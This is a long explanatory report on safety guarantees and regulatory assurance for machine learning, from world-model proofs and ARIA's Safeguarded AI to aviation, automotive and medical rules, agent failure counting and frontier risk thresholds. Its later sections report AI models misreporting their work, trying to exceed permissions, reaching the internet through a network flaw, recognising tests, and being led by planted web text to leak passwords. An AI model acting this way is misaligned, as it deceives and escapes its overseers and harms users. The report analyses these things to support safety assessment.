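| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

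Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has not covered, and a level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

The highest levels for models and specifications are mostly unattainable, but a system can use different levels for different parts. A robot might have a rigorous model of its own motors and a much cruder one of the people near it. Since nobody can predict people precisely, the paper suggests listing a range of things they might do and requiring the robot to be safe in every case. A monitor might treat other drivers the same way.

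At level 4, a specification uses logic for its overall structure and neural networks to define human concepts. "Never hit a pedestrian" then means "never hit anything that this network classifies as a pedestrian". Even with a perfect proof, the car could still hit a person whom the network failed to recognise, because the learned detector and its errors have moved from the controller into the specification.

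### Where the doubt goes

If a system harms someone despite a valid proof, then either an event happened that the proof allowed, the world model was wrong, or the specification failed to forbid the harm. The total probability of harm is therefore at most the sum of three probabilities:

P(harm) ≤ δ + m + s

Here δ is the probability of a violation that the verifier allows for, m is the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and s is the probability of a harm that the specification does not forbid. Suppose the verifier proves that δ is one in a billion, while m and s are each one in 1,000. The limit on the total is then about one in 500. Reducing δ to zero with a stronger proof would hardly change that limit.

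The paper gives a similar calculation for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of being safe in reality. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. If ε is one in a million, the chance of an error within an hour could be as high as 3.5 per cent. To support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, ε would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion, and nobody can measure a world model's accuracy that precisely.

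In a 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Nathan Labenz raised this problem with David Dalrymple, the paper's joint first author. Labenz said world models seemed to be "passing off my uncertainty from one place to another". Dalrymple replied that the new place is a better one for the uncertainty. Designs for machines are enormously complicated, and the proofs about them will be too, but the best scientific theories are simple and have survived centuries of testing. If a proof depends only on those theories, people can audit its assumptions without following every step.

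A proof that relies on assumptions is useful when those assumptions are simple and easy to test. An engineer can measure a car's braking on a dry road in an afternoon, but cannot find a rare mistake by inspecting a network's millions of parameters. The proof is less useful when it relies on assumptions about how people behave, which may be no easier to check than the network itself.

### Are physical guarantees only estimates?

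Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that nobody can have a formal guarantee about the physical world. Engineers can calculate how likely a drone is to crash or a bridge to fail, but they treat the results as estimates, usually based on how similar machines have performed. A proof, like the one about stopping distances, applies only to a model. The National Academies call formal methods the gold standard for high-assurance software, but give the same warning.

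Supporters accept that models can be wrong, but say that all engineering relies on such models. Engineers combine physics with experiments to find the strength of a beam or the life of a bearing, then calculate a limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. The disagreement is partly about the word "guarantee". A calculated limit can count as a performance guarantee, but Dickson is right that the word leads people to expect the certainty of a theorem.

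The supporters' reply works less well against his objection about missing data. Even a perfect theory can't predict an outcome without the initial conditions. To prove that a new molecule will not poison anyone, an analyst would need detailed facts about human cells, which differ from person to person and which nobody has fully measured. The paper concedes that physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic. It proposes to infer the missing facts from data and to use cautious limits where there are too few data. That may be reasonable, but the result then depends on statistical inference, which, like conformal prediction, is vulnerable to unrepresentative samples.

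The paper also argues that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow. A burglar can plan a successful robbery without being able to prove what every guard will do, because he needs only one plan that works and can change it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. Even if a capable AI system had an accurate world model, people might not be able to read or audit it.

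Dickson's remaining objection is that specifications are incomplete. The paper itself gives the example of a household robot that must clean, fetch things and ensure that no harm comes to people. An engineer can formalise "never press on a person with more than a certain force", but the robot could obey that rule and still leave a pan of oil on a hot stove. A rule about stoves would not cover other hazards. The paper acknowledges that a capable system may exploit the difference between a measurable rule and what people meant. It replies that other approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty, since developers must define in some way what a system should aim for, and that AI could help people find the gaps. This defends the proposal against rival approaches, but it does not make any particular specification complete.

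Supporters are more convincing about narrow machines. The paper suggests a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and a computer that provably nobody can log into without the right credentials. In the interview, Dalrymple described a factory that provably makes only protective masks. Its owners would need to prove only that the factory cannot make anything else, and would not have to define harm in general. He also suggested confining a dangerous AI system and asking it only questions with a single provably best answer, so that it could not hide anything in its choice of answer. He estimated that such questions might cover 5 to 12 per cent of economic output, which is a lot of work but leaves out most of what people want from AI.

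An intelligent adversary makes errors in a proof's model of the system more dangerous. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a computer's memory until electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about the software would not prevent this, because it assumes that memory keeps its contents. Such errors are rare in ordinary use, but an attacker can cause them on purpose. Supporters conclude that engineers should extend their proofs down to the hardware. Critics can reply that there may always be another layer below the one engineers have modelled.

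### What became of ARIA's programme

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. He planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system run part of a power grid or a supply chain only after verifying the system's plans against a world model. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced two of the nine research teams that would work on applications.

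ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need, but cancelled that part of the programme in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably develop the necessary capabilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

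ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but the existing projects continue. One project team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The programme had partly depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available. Its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes that hypothesis as falsified. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser, as director.

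In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. The programme now concentrates on using AI to prove that ordinary software and hardware are secure. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight such projects, including work on containing AI agents and on code used in millions of Android devices. In a further call for proposals, ARIA wants teams to work in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break what they have verified.

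Dalrymple said in 2026 that the programme's research on world models had produced mostly theory. He expected a document of several hundred pages on the mathematics in September and useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish. Programmers had started writing a database that checks proofs as people or AI agents add to them, but there was nothing yet that an outsider could use to model a power grid.

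ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, and Dalrymple still considers the original approach technically feasible. But computer security is a much easier subject for proof, because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs and engineers can often state exactly what the program must not do. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, used formally verified software on a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. The main obstacle was the amount of human work each proof required, which AI may now be able to reduce.

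If proofs became easier to produce, the remaining human work would matter more. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and some of the programme's money is for tools that help people examine them. Dalrymple proposed several demonstrations, including a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems. Engineers might prove that the firewall blocks every message without a valid key, and an AI system might write both the code and the proof. The proof would still be correct if an attacker stole a valid key and used it to shut down a pumping station.

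## How do regulators approve machine learning in aircraft, cars and medical devices?

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices rely on a mixture of test results, limits on what a learned component may do, and checks on how it was developed. None of the main rules requires a mathematical proof that the component is safe. Some rules include numbers, but these vary widely. A European regulation on driverless vehicles gives one death in 10 million hours as a possible limit, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised an eye test that misses about one case in eight.

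### Learning assurance in aircraft

Developers of conventional airborne software trace the code to its requirements, but this reveals little about a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore proposed extra process assurance, called learning assurance. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 defines it as the planned, systematic work done to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, perform well enough on new data and cope with unusual conditions.

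A developer first defines the operational design domain and shows that the training and test data represent it. After training the model, the developer estimates how much worse the model will perform on new data than on the training data, and tests it again in the form that will run on the aircraft. The aircraft also needs a way to detect inputs from outside the domain and respond safely. For instance, a camera-based landing aid might warn the pilots to ignore it in fog. EASA acknowledges that such monitoring is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings.

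When a system needs a numerical safety assessment, EASA departs from normal software practice and requires the developer to use the model's test results to make a cautious estimate of how often the learned component will fail. The risk should be no higher than that of an equivalent conventional system.

EASA will not at first accept learned components at design assurance levels A and B, which generally apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It will accept models trained without labelled examples only at level D. Manufacturers can normally assign a part a lower level if an independent part backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for parts of a learned component. The guidance therefore keeps machine learning, for now, out of functions that must meet the one-in-a-billion target.

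The agency also grades systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 a system only assists, for example by suggesting a radio frequency to the pilot. At Level 2 it can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override any action. At Level 3 people have little or no part while it operates. The 2024 paper covers the first two levels. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error.

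These papers are guidance, not law. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention a second one.

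The detailed engineering standard is also late. EUROCAE and SAE International, the European and American standards bodies, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The standard has two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), set a publication target of June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and a supporting document on worked examples due in mid-2027.

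The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and to draw on industry standards, so the timing of ED-324's publication matters to the agency too.

### From a safety objective to a miss rate

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving developers little guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system into evidence about its neural network. Pai (2025) offers a method for part of this task in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. He derives the accuracy that an aircraft's network needs from the risk permitted for the aircraft.

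His example is a camera that watches for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. A neural network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. If it detects the sign in at least six of them, the system can warn the crew. Pilots should see the sign anyway, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Engineers divide the limit among the parts of the system with a fault tree. The learned component may fail to confirm a sign on 4 flights in 10,000.
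2. They assume that an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, which halves the limit to 2 in 10,000.
3. The component fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images. If it misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of this is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
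4. The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4 per cent. Pai leaves a margin and requires the network to miss no more than 10 per cent of images.

With a 10 per cent error rate per image, the component would miss about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. The aircraft's safety objective therefore translates into a requirement of 90 per cent accuracy per image, which is lower than many benchmark scores. The requirement is this low because the pilots are the main safeguard and the network has 12 chances to detect each sign.

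Pai also calculates how many test images engineers need. To keep the probability that the measured miss rate is wrong by more than ε to at most δ, they need at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent images. He sets ε to 1.2 percentage points, half the margin between 10 and 12.4 per cent, and δ to one in 1,000, so they need 26,393 images.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- The camera works properly, and the images reach the network undistorted and in the right order.
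- Nothing else in the scene resembles a No Entry sign. False alarms are outside the calculation.
- The network does not change after training.
- The test images represent the airports where the aircraft will taxi, and those conditions stay stable.
- The network's misses are independent, with the same probability for every image.

Pai concedes that misses in successive images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements. He says engineers must check the finished component against every requirement, using realistic sequences of images. This defence works only if they test performance over the full sequence of images from each approach to a sign, as well as counting missed images.

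Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is too faded for the network to recognise, and that it detects every other sign perfectly. It misses 0.1 per cent of images, a hundredth of the permitted rate, but it misses signs five times as often as the limit allows. To test the limit on missed signs directly, engineers would need about 15,000 separate taxiing approaches without a missed sign, which a large airline could collect.

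The independence assumption would be much more dangerous if the failure were catastrophic. For a limit of one missed sign in a billion, the same formula requires the network to miss no more than about 2 per cent of images. A developer could demonstrate that in an afternoon with a good set of images, but testing the limit directly would take 3 billion approaches.

### Cars

Carmakers use several overlapping standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken wire or corrupted memory. At its strictest grade, random hardware faults should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. This limit does not cover wrong answers from a neural network that runs correctly on working hardware.

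ISO 21448 covers harm that a car can cause even when nothing in it has malfunctioned. For example, in March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. It discarded her earlier path with each change, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and the operator behind the wheel was not watching the road. Under ISO 21448, developers search for such weaknesses, set their own limit on the remaining risk because the standard doesn't specify one, and collect evidence that the car meets it.

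ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI, with guidance on data, training and monitoring. UL 4600, an American standard that the National Academies cite as a good example, requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles. It lists many hazards for developers to consider but sets no minimum level of safety for the vehicle.

These standards are generally voluntary. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve a driverless system before it goes on the road. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and can order recalls. Some states, including California, also require permits.

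European countries and many others require approval before a car can be sold. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires systems that drive in a motorway lane to avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving more generally, which its parent body was due to vote on in June. The draft combines a safety case, tests, audits of the manufacturer and reports from vehicles in service.

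The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to a numerical guarantee. It gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may propose another. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which at an average of 25 mph is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The European criterion is about a third of that rate. To show directly that it meets the criterion, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. A manufacturer cannot do that before selling its first vehicle, so the approval authority has to judge the claim from simulations, track tests and the safety case.

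### Factories and industrial plants

Industrial engineers start from IEC 61508, which links each safety integrity level to a range of failure rates. At level 4, a safety function that works continuously may fail dangerously no more than about once in 100 million hours. But as with ISO 26262, engineers calculate this rate from random hardware faults and rely mainly on careful development to prevent software mistakes. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above.

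ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies uses of AI by how directly the AI affects safety and by which of three classes the technology belongs to. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for Class III. A small decision tree might belong in Class I, but a large neural network almost certainly would not. The report does not impose requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would.

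An engineer can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the learned component a less critical job. Suppose a robot arm slows down when a learned camera system detects a worker nearby, and a conventional light curtain cuts the power if anyone comes within reach. The safety claim can rest on the light curtain alone, so a mistake by the camera system delays production but does not injure anyone. EASA takes a similar view of AI tools used by aviation companies, which may not need approval if somebody independently checks all of their output.

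### Medical devices

The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. The developers tested it on 900 people at 10 primary care sites. Before the test, they set targets of detecting more than 85 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 82.5 per cent of those without it. The device achieved about 87 and 90 per cent respectively.

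An aircraft instrument with this error rate would be useless, but the eye test is still useful because many people with diabetes do not get their eyes examined at all. Finding seven cases in eight at a routine appointment can save the sight of people no specialist would have seen. Patients who test negative also repeat the test later, which may find a case the first test missed, although the device may miss it again for the same reason.

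Most AI devices do not go through a trial like this. Their makers usually show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often by testing it on stored images, which may not represent later patients. The National Academies give the example of an imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used on military veterans or people in rural areas. The FDA can limit its approval to particular patients and cameras, but these limits mostly appear in the instructions, and hospital staff have to follow them.

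The FDA's rules for updates suit machine learning unusually well. Since a 2022 change in the law, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they might create. For example, the maker of an eye test could plan to retrain its model for a new camera and release the new version, without a new application, only if it still detects 85 per cent of cases in an agreed test. To make the model detect glaucoma too, the company would normally have to apply again, because that is a new use.

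This partly answers Littlewood's argument that engineers should treat a program as new after every fix. The regulator approves a test in advance, and each new version has to pass it. But a developer who keeps trying may pass by luck. If each inadequate version independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten will pass is about 40 per cent. A good plan therefore needs fresh test data and a limit on the number of attempts.

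Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. This reporting works better for a pump that stops than for a missed diagnosis, which may go unnoticed for years and may never be traced to the software. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA encouraged makers of AI devices to monitor how the devices perform in use.

### Why the limits differ

| Sector | Numerical target | Operating limits | Updates | Monitoring after approval |
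|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (EASA guidance) | Depends on severity; levels A and B excluded at first | Developer defines the domain and monitors for inputs outside it | Manufacturer controls changes and seeks approval where needed | Developer reassesses safety with data from service |
| Cars (EU and UN rules) | EU gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an example; UN uses a careful human driver | Manufacturer defines the conditions, and the system must recognise when they end | Changes that affect the approval go back to the authority | Manufacturer monitors the fleet and reports safety problems |
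| Industry (IEC 61508) | Failure rate for each safety integrity level, mainly covering hardware | Engineers specify them for each installation | Engineers reassess the parts affected | Operators record failures and demands |
| Medical devices (FDA) | Accuracy targets for the individual device | Approved use and instructions | Pre-approved plan or new application | Manufacturer reports deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |

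These differences arise mostly because regulators compare machine learning with whatever people would use instead, not because the possible failures differ in severity. A learned component that steers a car can kill someone as easily as many of the aircraft functions that EASA excludes. But in a car it replaces human drivers, who are involved in about 40,000 deaths a year in the United States. In an aircraft it would often replace conventional equipment with an excellent record, or add a new risk to a very safe flight. Comparing machine learning with the alternative is a reasonable way to reduce harm, but it makes approval in one sector weak evidence that the same model would be safe enough in another.

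### Specifying and testing by scenario

The National Academies propose changing how developers specify and test learned components. Engineers would first divide the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto a motorway, in different weather and with different road users. For each scenario, they would specify how much training data the component needs and how that data should vary. They would also set an accuracy target for each scenario, stricter where mistakes do more harm, so that good results by day could not make up for poor results at night.

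To estimate how much data a target error rate requires, designers would train the model on increasing amounts of data and plot its error. Suppose the error halves each time the data quadruples, and 10,000 images give an error rate of 4 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent would then take 160,000 images, and 0.1 per cent would take 16 million. The designers might then decide that a second sensor would be cheaper.

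A separate team would collect its own data and test every scenario. It would also check that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, predictions made with 99 per cent confidence should be right 99 per cent of the time. Once the system was in use, engineers would look for unfamiliar objects, collect examples of them and retrain the model. Regulators would then need a quick way to assess each new version, and something like the FDA's change plans could provide one.

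The catalogue could become very large. Five kinds of weather, three levels of light, ten manoeuvres and eight types of road user make 1,200 combinations. To support a claim of 99 per cent reliability in each, testers would need 299 trials without a failure per combination, or about 359,000 in total. Many combinations would require reliability well above 99 per cent.

It is also hard to know whether the catalogue is complete. The National Academies ask for an exhaustive set of scenarios, but find that many systems will meet situations nobody expected. If Uber's engineers had used a catalogue that omitted pedestrians outside crosswalks, their car could have passed every test in it. The Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and comparing the results. This should find some gaps, although Knight and Leveson's programmers made many of the same mistakes while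 working separately.

### Does a good process make a safe product?

Critics of process assurance say a developer can follow every step of a standard and still build something dangerous. In a 2007 report for the US National Research Council, Daniel Jackson, Martyn Thomas and Lynette Millett argued that following a prescribed process is not enough to show that software is dependable. They wanted developers to make explicit claims about the product and support them with direct evidence.

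This criticism applies especially to learning assurance. A team could document all its data, hold every review and employ independent testers, and its network might still miss faded signs. Confidence in the older process for airborne software comes largely from decades of safe flights, and learning assurance has no such record yet.

Supporters can reply that direct evidence has limits too. Tests cannot reveal most very rare failures, while careful development may prevent some that nobody would have thought to test for. Regulators also don't rely on process alone, since EASA asks for measured performance and continued monitoring. And the safety cases that critics prefer can turn into paperwork. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had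 assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

The best way to find out whether learning assurance works is to use it where failures are tolerable and count the failures. EASA says it will reconsider its exclusions as experience accumulates. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would fly a total of 3 million hours annually. If a learned component never failed, engineers could claim a failure rate below one in a million hours after one year, and below one in 10 million, the limit for a hazardous condition, after ten. They would need 1,000 years to claim a rate below one in a billion.

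## Can the standard be applied to general-purpose models and agents?

Counting failures in service works only if engineers know what a component is for, what counts as a failure, whether the component has changed and where people will use it. Engineers can meet these conditions fairly well for a camera that detects No Entry signs, but much less well for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, especially when it can act on its own.

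### A coding agent with internet access

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs to complete a job a user describes in ordinary language. If it has internet access, it can also read documentation, download other people's code and send data to other computers. One user may ask it to change the colour of a button, and another to move a hospital's records to a new server. A failure rate averaged over both jobs is of little use to the hospital.

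The choice of unit also makes a large difference. Suppose the agent does serious damage 20 times in a million tasks, and a task takes 50 actions on average. That is one failure in 50,000 tasks, or one in 2.5 million actions. A customer gives it a job of 10,000 actions. If the risk is the same for every task, the chance of serious damage is 0.002 per cent, but if the risk is the same for every action, the chance is 0.4 per cent, which is 200 times as high. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives some reason to expect the higher figure, because persistent models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When OpenAI's staff tried a long-running model, it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, and the company paused access.

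Failures are also hard to count. If a user asks the agent to tidy a project and it deletes a file the user wanted, people may disagree about whether it failed. If it writes a program with a security flaw, the harm may come a year later. The agent's own account of its work may be unreliable too. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, partly because the model was not always honest about what it had done, according to an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

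thezvi argues that developers should record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This choice can change the count enormously. If an agent tries to exceed its permissions 100 times in a million tasks, and safeguards block 99 of the attempts, an auditor who counts harm will find one failure and an auditor who counts attempts will find 100. Engineers need both numbers, because the first describes the whole system and the second describes how heavily it depends on its safeguards.

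A record of past failures is useful only while the system stays the same. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model did worse on tests of alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. A clean record for the first model would have been misleading evidence about the second. Customers can also change an agent's behaviour without retraining it, by giving it new instructions or connecting it to a new tool.

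The agent's environment includes any website it can reach, and strangers can change those sites at any time. Even an environment that developers control may not match their description of it. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a mistake in the network's settings to reach the internet, which its developers thought they had cut off. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access. That makes their environment easier to describe, but many customers buy a coding agent partly because it can use the internet.

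### Attackers and tests

People search for inputs that make a model misbehave, whereas corrosion and vibration damage an aircraft without anyone directing them at its weakest part. Suppose one request in 10 million would make the coding agent reveal its user's passwords. Testers who try a million random requests have about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. An attacker who tries 30 million has a 95 per cent chance, and can then put the successful wording on a web page for thousands of agents to read. The failure rate will then depend on how many agents read that page, not on the one in 10 million that a perfect random test would have measured.

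Aircraft manufacturers calculate how often parts will fail, and mostly leave bombs and hijackers to security services. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique from the University of York, points out that engineers have historically treated safety cases and security cases separately, despite efforts to combine them. The maker of a coding agent can't easily separate safety from security, because the same weakness may cause an accident or help an attacker.

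Models that behave differently when they detect a test are another difficulty, though not an entirely new one. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an engineer would normally claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. But only the 300 tests that the model did not recognise are informative, and they support a limit of one in 100. If the model recognises every test, the results support no limit. OpenAI recommends that developers measure how often models recognise tests and set levels at which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI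 plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers may still undercount, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Numerical limits on catastrophe

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the researchers behind Guaranteed Safe AI, wants developers to show, as airliner makers must, that the probability of a catastrophe is very low before they release a system. For human extinction, he has suggested a limit of about one in 100 million per year, by analogy with the limits on nuclear meltdowns.

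For a population of 8 billion, an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million averages 80 deaths a year, about as many as occur on the world's roads in 35 minutes. The limit is therefore not especially strict, even before counting the future generations who would never be born. But a developer could not use a service record to show that it had met the limit, because the 3/T rule would require 300 million years without an extinction, and nobody would survive an extinction to record it. The developer would have to calculate the probability from a model of how the catastrophe might happen.

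Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, examined how such limits could work in practice. They distinguish three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | What it limits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computation used in training | The EU's 10²⁵ operations, above which extra duties apply | Only loosely related to danger |
| Capability | What a model can do | Ability to help a novice attack critical infrastructure | Leaves out how likely anyone is to use it |
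| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | A maximum increase in the yearly chance of a major cyberattack | Very hard to estimate |

A risk threshold can help a company choose a capability threshold. Suppose society will accept an increase of one in 1,000 in the yearly chance of a disastrous attack on a water system. Suppose also that experts think 20 groups a year will attempt an attack, and that one successful attack in ten would be disastrous. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 2,000, because 20 × 1/10 × 1/2,000 = 1/1,000. The company would look for the skill level at which a model starts to exceed that limit, and require stronger safeguards from that level up.

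Nearly every number in this calculation is a matter of opinion. Koessler and colleagues explain that there have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts depend on models and expert judgement. The knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about the number and skill of the attackers. The number of attackers affects the result: if 200 groups try instead of 20, the acceptable increase falls to one in 20,000.

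Breaking an attack into stages and asking different experts about each one makes it harder for a company to get the answer it wants, but the errors multiply. If there are five stages and the estimate for each is typically off by a factor of three, the final estimate will typically be off by a factor of about 12, provided the errors are independent. If every expert is too optimistic by a factor of three, the final estimate will be too low by a factor of 243.

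The risk from a new model is usually measured as an increase over some baseline, so someone also has to decide whether the baseline includes competitors' models. If it does, and ten companies have equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own adds almost nothing to the danger from the other nine, even if together they have increased it greatly. It is no easier to agree on an acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for certain Swiss installations.

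Koessler and colleagues still think risk estimates are worth having. A company that sets its risk limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Estimates in common units, such as expected deaths, let it compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons and spend its safety budget where it will do the most good. But a fixed limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, as NASA did when it replaced the boosters' recorded failure rate with an assumed one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, and rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. This is sensible while estimates are so uncertain, but it is much weaker than Russell's proposal, because a developer who cannot show that the risk is low may still go ahead.

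### What companies use instead

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities sets a threshold for the severity of harm but not for its probability. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Instead of a probability limit, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk once a model reaches a High or Critical level of capability. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed those levels.

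Researchers have not agreed on a numerical method either. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss priorities for AI safety research. Russell helped to plan the resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which lists quantitative risk assessment as an open research problem. Song, Xue and colleagues write that better measurements would reduce the need for large safety margins.

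According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities at the end of November 2026 or shortly afterwards. They want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words.

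Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it has no direct connection to harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. Requiring proof before a model passes each limit resembles Russell's idea, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce this requirement.

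### A safety case for a model that cannot hack

Since developers cannot yet calculate a trustworthy probability, many have turned to safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them partly because developers can choose whichever methods suit a particular system. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, helped to write one of the more detailed templates. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that releasing a model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because the model is not skilled enough, even without safeguards. In simplified form, the argument depends on five claims:

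1. Every attack is either conventional or novel. The developer can test for conventional attacks before release and watch for novel ones afterwards.
2. For conventional attacks, it is enough to rule out the easiest dangerous cases. In one such case, the model makes a person with no technical training as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
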